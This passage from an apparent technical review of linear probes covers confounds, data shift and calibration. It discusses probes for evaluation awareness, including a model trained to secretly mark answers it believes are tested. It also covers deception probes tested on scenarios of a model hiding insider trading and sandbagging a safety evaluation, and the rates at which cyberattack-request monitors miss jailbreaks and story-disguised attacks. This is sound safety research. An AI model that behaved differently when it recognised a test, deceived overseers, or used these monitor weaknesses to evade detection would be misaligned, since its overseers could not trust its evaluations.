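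To address the first limitation, Jayabahu used a version in which the model must infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 of an instructed Gemma and later rose to 1.000, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. This pattern is hard to explain by copying, but no model reliably deceived rivals in this version. The trained model also shows little sign of using the recovered direction. When Jayabahu added the direction to the activations at several strengths, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful.

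### When each label has its own dataset

Complete agreement is common outside games, because researchers often take each class from a different dataset. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines such a case in Qwen3 14B. The researchers took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks and labelled them by the kind of reasoning the benchmark is meant to require: deductive for LogiQA, inductive for ARC-Challenge and abductive (finding the best explanation) for αNLI. At layer 32, a linear probe predicted these labels with 100% accuracy.

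The researchers then used regression to predict each activation from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and subtracted the prediction. A probe on what remained was about 33.5% accurate, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They concluded that the separation was "entirely format-driven".

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the source dataset is the label under another name. Regressing on it subtracts each dataset's average activation, which leaves all three classes with the same average. The mean difference is then zero. With classes of equal size, logistic regression also does best, on the data used for the regression, by giving each class a probability of one third. Suppose the model had a dedicated number for the kind of reasoning, set to 1 for deductive, 2 for inductive and 3 for abductive questions. After the subtraction it would be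 0 for every question. Accuracy would therefore fall to chance whether the probe had detected reasoning or format. (The regression included a penalty, so the subtraction was not quite complete.)

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove real signal, and suggest regressing out only length and the number of options, which they did not try. In a more informative check, they tested the probe on the two benchmarks that both have four options. It was still nearly perfect, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. Topic, vocabulary or reasoning could still contribute. They also report 33.3% accuracy for a classifier given only the number of options. That baseline seems to have failed, because it should have reached about 67%: having two options identifies αNLI, and a guess between the other two benchmarks is right half the time.

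To look for differences in how the model reasons, they also compared its written reasoning with descriptions of the three kinds. The best match was the intended kind 42.5% of the time. They call this marginally above chance, but if the figure covers all 750 questions, guessing would rarely exceed 37%. The model's reasoning may differ slightly between kinds, or the comparison may be detecting the topic.

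Finally, they tried steering the model by adding the difference between two classes' average activations while it reattempted questions it had got wrong. This corrected 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions of the same size. Five of the 20 random directions apparently did at least as well, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. Random directions are a good control, but the test used at most 15 questions, so the difference amounts to about one question. A test this small would detect only a very large effect, and correcting wrong answers is an indirect measure of whether the kind of reasoning changed.

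The probe may well have detected format, but showing this would take questions whose source doesn't determine the kind of reasoning they require, such as deductive and inductive questions from the same benchmark.

### Probes for evaluation awareness

The confound in the opening table is a problem in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would make safety evaluations misleading, so several groups have tried to detect this recognition with probes. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on prompts for all four cells. The usual two cells contained standard benchmark questions and the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations, matched in length. For the third, a language model rewrote real messages as benchmark questions, for example with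 four answer options. The fourth contained opening lines from a dataset of test dialogues. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as a test.

| Cells used in training | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual | Real use, casual | Real use, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and third columns | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

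The probe trained in the usual way responded almost entirely to format. Rewriting the real messages in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to structure rather than formality.

The second row is weaker evidence that the other probe learned to recognise tests. Both real-use cells come from the same ChatGPT conversations and both test cells come from other datasets, so the source still predicts the label. Devbunova also tested this probe on a random fifth of the same data. The probe could have learned to label dialogue lines and original benchmark questions as tests, and anything from ChatGPT conversations as real use, even after rewriting. The labels are also debatable. A single line of dialogue doesn't look like a test, and a multiple-choice question does, whoever first asked it, so a model that was good at recognising tests might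 classify both differently.

Other researchers use matched pairs, which present the same task once as a test and once as ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its direction from 16 such pairs, matched in style, length and topic, and argues that the matching makes the direction unlikely to capture unrelated features. Matching removes differences between tasks, but the two versions in each pair still differ in the words that announce the test, so the direction may represent those words.

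Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much a probe direction depends on the wording of the prompts used to build it. He wrote six ways of announcing a test and six of suggesting ordinary use, and placed all 36 combinations around identical tasks. Directions built from the same combination but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different combinations had a similarity of 0.37. The wording also changed the sign of the correlation between probe score and the logarithm of model size. Across four sizes of Qwen 2.5, the correlation was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15. Two earlier studies had disagreed about its sign, and both results fall within the range Noël obtained by changing the wording alone.

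Noël also estimated how high a meaningless direction would score. These studies report the largest distance of AUROC from 0.5 at any layer, which is above zero even for a random direction. He randomly swapped the "test" and "ordinary" labels within one study's pairs and recalculated the direction. It scored 70% to 116% as high as the published results. The prompts used for scoring partly explain this, since word counts alone separate the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993.

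All these studies label prompts by their source or wording, although the question is whether the model recognised them as tests. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created a label for recognition itself by training Qwen3.5 27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The symbol responds to more than format, since it appeared in less than 1% of answers on every benchmark they report when the system prompt stated that the conversation was not a test.

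They then used ten linear probes, built on the original model, to predict the symbol before the model wrote it. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four datasets, and the four directions from contrasting prompts had medians of 0.45 to 0.56. One of those four reached 0.931 on a single benchmark, but this is unimpressive because the first word of the prompt there predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. On the other three datasets, the same direction scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The extra training may have moved the relevant directions, so probes might do better on an unmodified model. Still, the model relied on conspicuous cues such as answer formats, which should have made recognition easier to detect than in most realistic cases.

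### Choosing a remedy

If a team can fill all four cells, it should train the probe on equal numbers of prompts from each. In the opening example, keeping 50 prompts per cell would leave only 200 of the 1,000. Giving each conflicting prompt nine times the weight would keep them all, but half of the total weight would fall on 100 prompts, few enough for a large probe to memorise. Writing new prompts for the small cells is better, provided that the tests and the ordinary prompts don't come from different sources, as Devbunova's did. A team can prevent this by writing all four versions of every underlying question, and it should keep those versions together when splitting the data.

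A crossed design balances only the nuisance variables its designer thought of. Matched pairs also hold unnoticed ones constant, because most of the text stays the same. But they don't control for whatever the edits have in common, such as Noël's framings or the verbal cues that remained in Schwarz's pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Using many independent wordings reduces this problem. Noël estimates that comparing models reliably would take at least nine or ten wordings, and that adding more tasks instead would hardly help.

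Fitting on mixed cases, as Jayabahu did, can work with whatever conflicting examples are available, but somebody has to label them. A team that wants to catch a model lying may have no confirmed lies to train on. It can stage some, but staged lies may differ from spontaneous ones in ways that the probe picks up. Nuisance variables that the experimenter can randomise, such as the letters in Jayabahu's game, are easier to deal with.

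Regression is useful when the nuisance variable is recorded and only partly agrees with the label. In the earlier formula, regressing the activations on format removes format's direction v, but it also removes the part of the label that format predicts. This leaves (t − ρf)·u, and the distance between the class averages shrinks to 1 − ρ² of its original size. At 90% agreement, 36% of the distance remains, so a probe can still find the property if there isn't too much noise. At 99% agreement only 4% remains, and at 100%, as with Sahoo and colleagues' datasets, none does. A low score after regression is therefore informative only if the agreement was well short of complete. Regression removes only linear traces of the nuisance variable, and the team should fit it on the training data alone.

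When the classes come from natural sources that differ in too many ways to cross or match, researchers can still leave one source at a time out of training and test the probe on it. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays, using nine collections that differed in language, topic and mix of levels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes' average agreement with the assigned levels was 0.587 on held-out essays from the same collections and 0.379 on collections left out of training. Their lead over a baseline that used only essay, sentence and word length fell from 0.141 to 0.043.

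## Does the probe work on data unlike its training data?

The proficiency probes lost about a third of their score when Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan tested them on essay collections left out of training. A drop like this can happen because the activations on the new data don't contain the property in a linearly readable form, or because they contain it along a direction that the old probe doesn't read. The old probe's score can be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a second probe.

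### Testing with two probes

A team with labels for some of the new data can score the frozen probe on it, then refit the probe on one part of the new data and score that version on the rest. If the two do about equally well, the old direction also works on the new data. If the frozen probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, the property is still linearly recoverable, but along another direction. If both fail, the team has not recovered the property linearly from that data. The model may not compute the property there, for example because it hasn't learned whether the statements are true. The team may also have too few labels, or too many wrong ones.

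The refitted probe needs roughly as many training examples as the original had. With only 50 labels, it could do worse than the frozen probe even if a better direction exists. AUROC is also the best metric to compare first because it doesn't depend on a threshold, and a new writing style can make the original threshold unsuitable by raising or lowering every score.

Whether a frozen probe transfers depends largely on an angle. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, show this with coloured shapes. Take a mean-difference probe that separates red squares from red circles, and apply it to blue shapes. Let u_red be the average activation of red squares minus that of red circles, let u_blue be the same difference for blue shapes, and let α be the cosine similarity between the two. The probe's error rate on blue shapes is then approximately

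error ≈ Φ(−α‖u_blue‖ / 2σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the probe's scores within a blue class, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. The formula assumes that the scores are roughly normal and that the threshold sits midway between the two blue averages, so it describes the old direction with a new threshold. If the blue averages are 4σ apart, a perfectly aligned probe gets 2.3% of blue shapes wrong. The error is 16% at α = 0.5, 50% at α = 0 and 84% at α = −0.5.

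Yang and colleagues call this alignment "abstraction", a term from neuroscience. In an image network they trained on pictures of 3D shapes, it levelled off well below 1, so a fully trained network can have somewhat different directions for the same property in different contexts.

Negation can make α negative. Suppose a model represents statements about cities with two numbers. The first is positive if the statement is true. The second has twice the magnitude and is positive if the named city is in the named country, whether or not the statement contains "not".

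| Statement | Activation | Trained on affirmative, (1, 2) | Trained on negated, (1, −2) | Trained on both, (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is in Germany (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | 3 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Germany (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −5 | −1 |

Among affirmative statements, the true ones are exactly those that name a matching pair, so the first probe uses both coordinates. When this probe is frozen and applied to the two negated statements, it ranks them in the wrong order, for an AUROC of 0. A probe refitted on the negated statements gets 1.0. A probe trained on both kinds of statement also gets 1.0, because the second coordinate averages out. The frozen probe's failure therefore doesn't rule out a single direction that works everywhere, and a team should also train a probe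 on both kinds of statement before concluding that there is none.

If truth moves the activation by a and matching moves it by b, then α = (a² − b²)/(a² + b²), which is −0.6 here. If a and b were swapped, α would be 0.6 and the affirmative probe would classify all four statements correctly.

### The dispute over negation

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks on a language model's activations to predict whether statements were true. Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that such probes failed on negated statements. According to Bajwa and Poesio's *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Marks and Tegmark took this failure as a sign that the probes might have found features that merely correlated with truth in their training data. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark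 reported linear directions that separate true from false statements and transfer across datasets, including to negated statements.

Marks and Tegmark's probes did not always transfer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their published results with those of a text-only classifier. In one test, the training statements said that one number was larger than another, and the test statements said that it was smaller. The mean-difference probe was 7% accurate on Llama 2 13B and 55% accurate on the 70B version, where chance is 50%. The text-only classifier was 0% accurate. The order of numbers that makes a "larger" statement true makes a "smaller" statement false, so a classifier that has learned the order gets every test statement wrong. The probe on the 13B model seems to have done nearly the same.

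Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth Is Universal* (2024). They described truth with two directions, one that holds for all statements and one that flips under negation, like the two coordinates in the table. On this account, a probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two directions, but training on both affirmative and negated statements can separate them.

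Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that whether a probe transfers also depends on the model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, in eight Llama models. If any AUROC above 0.5 counts as success, the probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, on four in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five in Llama 3.1 70B and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues conclude that the weaker models are inconsistent, rather than the probes. But an AUROC just above 0.5 is barely better than chance, and a probe trained only on affirmative statements can fail even when the model has a consistent truth direction, as the Paris example shows.

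How well a probe transfers also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements classified similar statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and they transferred well only in the middle layers. This would happen if early layers mostly represent whether the terms belong together and the model accounts for the "not" only later. The positive and negative findings from 2023 can therefore both be right, for different models, layers and training statements.

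A probe trained on several domains together can find a shared truth direction that single-domain probes miss. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth transferred well to the other four. Probes trained on sycophancy did not transfer to these five types, and probes trained on what the paper calls "expectation-inverted" lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on them. But a probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one.

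### Changing one thing at a time

Most of these comparisons change the topic, the phrasing and the source of the false statements at the same time. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) separated such changes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They paired each of 500 questions from MedQA, a collection based on US medical licensing exams, with the correct answer and a wrong one. A language model then rewrote every pair as textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual internet writing.

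The researchers trained linear probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to predict whether the answer was correct. They used 400 of the questions in textbook style for training and tested the probes on the other 100 questions in each style. They also trained probes on seven medical specialties and tested them on eight others, and they tested the MedQA probes on two other exam collections, MMLU-medical and MedMCQA.

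| Test data | Mean AUROC | Fall from the matching baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook style | 0.775 | |
| Patient style | 0.728 | 0.047 |
| Casual style | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Clinical notes | 0.631 | 0.144 |
| Other specialties | 0.753 | 0.031 |
| MMLU-medical | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA | 0.56 | 0.21 |

A change in writing style lowers the test score by about 0.10 on average, half the fall on MedMCQA. This somewhat understates the effect of style, because Mishra and colleagues picked the best layer for each style by its test score. When they chose the layer using only textbook questions, as they did for the other collections, the average fall was 0.16.

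Some failures were clearly caused by an answer's wording. For example, the probe on Llama 3 8B scored a correct answer 0.000 when it stated that a drug was "not likely to be the causative agent". Training on all four styles raised AUROC on the three unfamiliar styles by an average of 0.061 and lowered it on textbook prose by at most about 0.03. But a probe trained only on patient style did about as well across the four styles as one trained on all four (0.728 against 0.729).

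The large fall on MedMCQA is harder to explain. Its questions are much shorter than MedQA's, so Mishra and colleagues had a language model expand 100 of them into MedQA-style case descriptions, leaving the answers unchanged. AUROC stayed at 0.56, but rose to 0.727 when the model also rewrote the answers. They rule out question format as the cause and suspect the way MedMCQA's wrong answers are constructed.

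Answer length could also explain some of the drop. The rewriting model tended to make correct answers longer, so counting words gave an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten MedQA questions but only 0.52 on the original MedMCQA ones. The probe may have learned to use length, which would help it on rewritten answers but not on original ones. When the researchers trained and tested probes on MedQA's original answers, where counting words also gave 0.52, mean AUROC was 0.653. The drop from that score to MedMCQA's 0.56 would be about 0.09, although a probe trained on original answers might score differently on MedMCQA. The main probe can't be relying on length alone, since it still reached 0.68 to 0.70 for the two larger models on 84 questions that patients had posted online, where counting words gave 0.51.

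Comparing the frozen probe with a refitted one gives a clear result only for the rewritten MedMCQA questions, where they scored 0.727 and 0.766. The old direction was therefore nearly as good as a new one, although the refitted score comes from only 20 held-out questions. For the original questions, there is indirect evidence of another direction. A probe trained on them scored only 0.607 on MedQA, but it must have found some signal of correctness, because it reached 0.670 on MMLU-medical, about as high as the MedQA probe. Its score on held-out MedMCQA questions would show how much of the MedQA probe's failure on the original questions comes from the direction and how much from questions these small models can't answer.

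### More than 2,000 probes under five degrees of shift

Mishra and colleagues' probes judged answers that someone else had written. Probes can also predict whether the model's own answer is correct. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 such probes for *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* and released the test framework as ProbeDrift. They kept the number of training examples at 1,800 and changed where those examples came from. In the mildest setting, the examples came from the same dataset as the test. In the others, they came from a mixture of other datasets, one other dataset for the same task, several datasets for a different task, or a single dataset for a different task.

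Because an answer can be partly correct, they use a measure called the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) in place of AUROC. They discard answers one at a time, starting with those the probe rates least reliable, and track the average quality of the answers that remain. If A is the area under that curve, then

PRR = (A_probe − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

so 1 is a perfect ordering, 0 is chance and negative values are worse than chance.

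Take four answers, two right and two wrong. Before anything is discarded, the average quality is 0.5. Suppose the probe discards a wrong answer, then a right one, then a wrong one. The averages are then 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.67. A perfect ordering discards both wrong answers first and has a mean of 0.79, while random discarding stays at 0.5. The PRR is therefore 0.17/0.29, or about 0.57. (The AUROC would be 0.75.)

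The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The probe is a small neural network rather than a linear probe, and it reads either the middle or the last layer. The baseline, which needs no training, is the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

| Training data | Short answers, middle layer | Short answers, last layer | Short answers, baseline | Long answers, middle layer | Long answers, baseline |
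|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Mixture of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the middle-layer probe beats the baseline only when its training data match the test data. Stacey and colleagues tested eleven probing methods on two models, in four settings where the test data differed from the training data. A probing method beat the baseline in only one of the 88 comparisons, by 0.59 to 0.57, and that method includes the answer probability. On long answers the baseline is useless, so a probe trained on matching data helps, but it loses most of its advantage when the test data differ.

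Training on a more similar task didn't always produce a better probe. In both models, the middle-layer probe did better on short answers when trained on several datasets for a different task than when trained on one dataset for the same task. Variety in the training data may matter more than similarity of task.

Stacey and colleagues also trained and tested separate linear probes on each dataset. These probes still worked well, so the activations still contained information about correctness, but the relation between the two had changed across datasets.

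Several design choices have little effect on a probe's performance on data like its training data, but a large effect on other data. These PRRs are averages over two models and three datasets.

| Probe | Same dataset | Different task |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, middle layer, averaged over the answer's tokens | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| The same at the last layer | 0.52 | −0.05 |
| The same at the middle layer, last token of the answer only | 0.57 | 0.09 |
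| Linear, middle layer, trained by gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Linear, middle layer, exact least-squares solution | 0.39 | 0.05 |

Tests on the same dataset alone would show almost no advantage to averaging activations across tokens instead of using only the last token's. A linear probe trained by gradient descent transfers as well as the small network. A linear probe fitted with the exact solution transfers much worse, probably because it overfits when the activations have more dimensions than there are training examples. Small differences in score may be due to the choice of random seed. With five seeds, the middle-layer probe's average score on a different task for Llama was 0.22, compared with 0.30 for the single seed in the main results.

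The poor results on long answers also depend on how correctness is measured. The scores in both tables use AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency with a reference answer. For Llama's answers to biomedical questions, a probe trained and scored with AlignScore had a PRR of 0.39 on familiar data and 0.19 after training on a different task. When both training and scoring used a language model's judgments instead, the figures were 0.69 and 0.46. Noisy correctness labels can therefore make it look as if a probe doesn't transfer.

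### Long prompts at Google

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind dealt with a shift in prompt length, which any deployed monitor might face. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These prompts can be up to about a million tokens long, and training on prompts of that length takes a lot of compute, so they trained most probes on short ones. The table shows the datasets used at each stage. Its last two columns give the error rates of a linear probe that averages its score over all tokens and of the design they selected. An error is a false alarm on a harmless prompt or a miss on an attack.

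| Data | Training | Validation | Test | Linear average | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | yes | yes | yes | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | yes | no | yes | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| Harmless security conversations | yes | no | yes | 8.2% | 11.5% |
| Ordinary requests in very long prompts | no | no | yes | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes | 13.7% | 8.6% |
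| Attacks that build up over a conversation | yes | no | yes | 63.3% | 26.3% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | no | no | yes | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Known jailbreaks | no | no | yes | 70.5% | 2.4% |
| Attacks disguised as part of a story | no | no | yes | 47.6% | 42.5% |

No prompt appears in more than one stage, and the researchers also used different kinds of data at each stage. For example, the ordinary prompts in the test data were all coding requests, which were absent from the ordinary prompts in the validation data. They chose each probe's threshold on the validation data, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

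The linear probe missed almost every attack in very long prompts because it averages its scores over all the tokens. If 500 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt contain the attack, they get less than a thousandth of the weight in that average. The probe's direction still worked when Kramár and colleagues changed only how it combines the scores. Their version takes a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token, and uses the highest value the average reaches. It missed only 1.7% of the attacks in long prompts.

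The probe also raised false alarms on 13.6% of the harmless long prompts and 75.4% of the harmless security conversations. A long prompt gives the running average many chances to cross the threshold by accident. If each stretch of text has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing it, a prompt with 100,000 independent stretches has about a 10% chance of raising a false alarm.

The selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network, takes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens, and takes its final score from the highest window. Trained only on short prompts, it caught 97% of the attacks in long prompts with few false alarms. Another design, trained on long prompts, caught 98.7%, but its training cost 22 times as much. Both probes missed many of the attacks that a language model had disguised as part of a story. The selected probe missed 42.5% of them, and the probe trained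 on long prompts missed 35.5%.

### Deception probes that transferred

Probes sometimes work in situations quite different from their training data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect deception (*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, 2025). One training set consisted of simple facts that the model stated under an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. The test scenarios were more elaborate, and included the model hiding its insider trading from its manager and deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. The probes distinguished deceptive from honest responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999.

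The training design may help explain this. Bajwa and Poesio, who reuse it, give the example of an unfinished reply that begins "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The probed words are identical in both versions, and only the instruction before them differs. Like other matched pairs, this keeps the reply's topic and wording from affecting the direction, but the instruction can still affect it. The scenarios also tend to describe or invite the deception in their text, and when the text no longer did so, the performance of the sandbagging probes that Boxo and colleagues tested fell to chance.

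Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, report that this kind of probe can fail even in straightforward scenarios, including by flagging responses that weren't deceptive. The choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance. A single improved probe raised AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. They picked those probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit, but tests on synthetic data suggest that a team could reach it if it knew in advance which type to expect. The Apollo probes' success thus applies to the kinds of deception in their tests, and other kinds may need different probes.

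### Choosing the shifts in advance

A team can nearly always find one dataset that its probe transfers to and another that it doesn't, so it should choose the tests before it has any scores. Published work has no common standard for these tests. Stacey and colleagues surveyed papers on probes for answer correctness and found that no two used the same combination of shifted datasets, and 54% of the papers tested only one type of shift.

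The best guide to choosing test data is how the probe will be used. For a medical assistant, the team might list patients' own wording, abbreviations in clinical notes, specialties missing from the training data and questions from another country's exams. Surface similarity to the training data is a less reliable guide. Mishra and colleagues found that the patients' online posts differed more from MedQA than either exam collection did on every surface measure they used, yet the probes for the two larger models did better on the posts than on MedMCQA. A probe can also do poorly on data related to its training data. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that a standard probe trained on one collection of maths problems, MATH, reached an AUROC of only 0.63 on another, GSM8K. Describing each activation by its relation to a fixed set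 of example inputs raised this to 0.75.

Testing each change separately shows which one makes the probe less accurate, but changes can also occur together. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) asked six models to recall which task a prompt had assigned to which person or thing, and used a frozen linear probe to detect wrong answers. When the vocabulary, the style of the distracting text or its amount changed, the probe detected wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did in all six models. With two changes at once, it did better in five of the six.

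The team should also decide beforehand which baseline the probe has to beat and how large a drop in performance it will accept, and set aside enough new labels to refit the probe. It should choose the layer, the threshold and the way of combining tokens without looking at the shifted test data. If it redesigns the probe after seeing a failure, as Kramár and colleagues did for long prompts, the data that revealed the failure are now development data. The team then needs to test the new design on a different shift to find out whether it transfers more widely.

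Saying that a probe "generalises" means little without saying which kinds of data it was tested on. A useful report would state that a probe trained on short prompts misses 3% of attacks in prompts of nearly a million tokens, 26% of attacks that build up over a conversation, and 42% of attacks disguised as part of a story. Someone who wanted to use the probe on an agent that reads web pages could then see that none of these figures covers their case.

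## Can the probe's scores be read as probabilities?

The miss rates of Google's probes depend on both how well the probes rank prompts and where the team set the threshold. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance only if the probe is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. A probe with a high AUROC can still be poorly calibrated or have a useless threshold.

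The six statements from the two-dimensional example show how. If x is the first coordinate, which is 2 for true statements and 1 for false ones, each of these probes ranks them perfectly:

| Score | p for true statements | p for false statements | Accuracy at p = 0.5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x − 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 100% | 1.0 |
| x + 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 10x − 15 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 100% | 1.0 |

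Adding 3 to every score makes the probe classify every statement as true. Multiplying the original scores by 10 changes no classification but improves calibration, because the original probe assigned a probability of only 0.62 to statements that were all true.

### Measuring calibration

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort examples into bins by predicted probability and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of positives there:

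ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / n) × |average prediction in bin b − share of positives in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of examples in bin b and n is the total. The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. Lower values are better for both measures.

Suppose a probe scores 100 statements, and all 20 statements in each bin get the same probability.

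| Predicted probability | True statements | Observed share | Gap | Average (p − y)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4 of 20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.170 |
| 0.30 | 7 of 20 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.230 |
| 0.50 | 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.250 |
| 0.70 | 11 of 20 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.270 |
| 0.90 | 14 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.250 |

The ECE is the average gap, 0.10, and the Brier score is 0.234. Replacing each prediction with the observed share would lower the ECE to 0 but the Brier score only to 0.219, because true and false statements in the same bin would still get the same score.

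A useless probe can have a perfect ECE. Since 46 of the 100 statements are true, a probe that outputs 0.46 for every statement has an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of only 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.248, worse than that of the miscalibrated probe.

### Two repairs

Platt scaling keeps the probe's score s and fits two new numbers, a and c, on labelled examples that the probe hasn't seen:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·s + c)))

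This is logistic regression with a single input. It can shift, stretch or compress the scores, but it can't change their order as long as a is positive.

Isotonic regression allows any mapping from score to probability that never decreases. Suppose five examples, ordered from lowest to highest score, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third labels are in the wrong order, so the method merges those examples and gives both a probability of 0.5. The resulting probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. This flexibility helps when the distortion isn't a simple shift or stretch, but the method can overfit when there are few examples. Here, it assigns a probability of 1 based on only two examples.

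Mishra and colleagues tried both repairs on their probes for correct medical answers, in all 16 combinations of four models and four writing styles. They fitted the repairs on half of the held-out answers and measured ECE with ten bins on the other half.

| Mean ECE over four models | Raw | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook style | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient style | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
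| Clinical notes | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Casual style | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Mean | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

Each condition had only about 100 test answers, so even a perfectly calibrated probe would show some expected calibration error (ECE). If the answers are spread evenly, with ten in each of the ten bins, the share of correct answers in a bin with true probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/10), and its average distance from p is about 0.8 times that. Averaged over bins centred on 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95, this gives an expected ECE of about 0.10.

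Mishra and colleagues treat an ECE below 0.05 as good calibration, and after Platt scaling only one of the 16 conditions met that standard. But even a perfectly calibrated probe with evenly filled bins would usually have failed because of sampling noise, and the rescaled scores on textbook answers may be about as well calibrated as this test can detect. Platt scaling tends to leave some bins empty, which makes the noise slightly smaller. The noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 0.02 would take about 2,500 answers per condition. Noise can't explain the raw scores, which had an ECE of at least 0.19 in every condition even on all 200 held-out answers.

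Mishra and colleagues suspect that isotonic regression did worse than Platt scaling because it overfitted. That can't be the whole reason, since it did nearly as well on textbook answers with the same amount of data. Fitting a mapping on one style of answer and applying it to another could also produce this pattern, but they don't make clear whether they fitted a separate mapping for each style.

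The raw scores were probably so extreme because the probes were trained on only 800 answers in at least 2,304 dimensions. A probe that can separate its training data almost perfectly reduces its training loss by increasing its weights, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. For one statistics question, the probe on Llama 3 8B gave the wrong answer a probability of 1.000 and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which are less extreme, but the wrong answer still scored higher.

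### Thresholds on new data

The best cutoff can also change with the data. For Llama 3 8B, the cutoff that best separated correct from wrong answers was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for the patient style, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for casual writing. Moving the cutoff reclassified few answers, though, because most of the raw scores were close to 0 or 1. Across the 16 conditions, using the best cutoff instead of 0.5 raised accuracy by an average of about four percentage points. This gain is an upper limit, because Mishra and colleagues picked the cutoffs on the test answers.

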